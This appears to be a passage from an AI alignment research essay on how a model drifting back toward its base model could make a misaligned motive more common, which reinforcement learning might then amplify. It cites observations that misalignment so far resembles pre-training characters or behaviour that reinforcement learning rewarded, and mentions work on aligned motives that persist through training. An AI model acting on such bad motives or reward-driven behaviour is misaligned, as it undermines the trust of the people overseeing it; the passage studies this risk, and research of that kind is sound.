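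The starting point therefore matters more than the amount of drift. A partial return to the base model could do harm if it made a bad motive the more common one and further training then amplified it. Clymer and colleagues observe that most misalignment so far resembles either characters from the pre-training text or behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded. This makes the first step conceivable, but no experiment has shown the whole sequence. Geodesic works on the opposite possibility, a model whose aligned motives are strong enough before reinforcement learning to persist through it.
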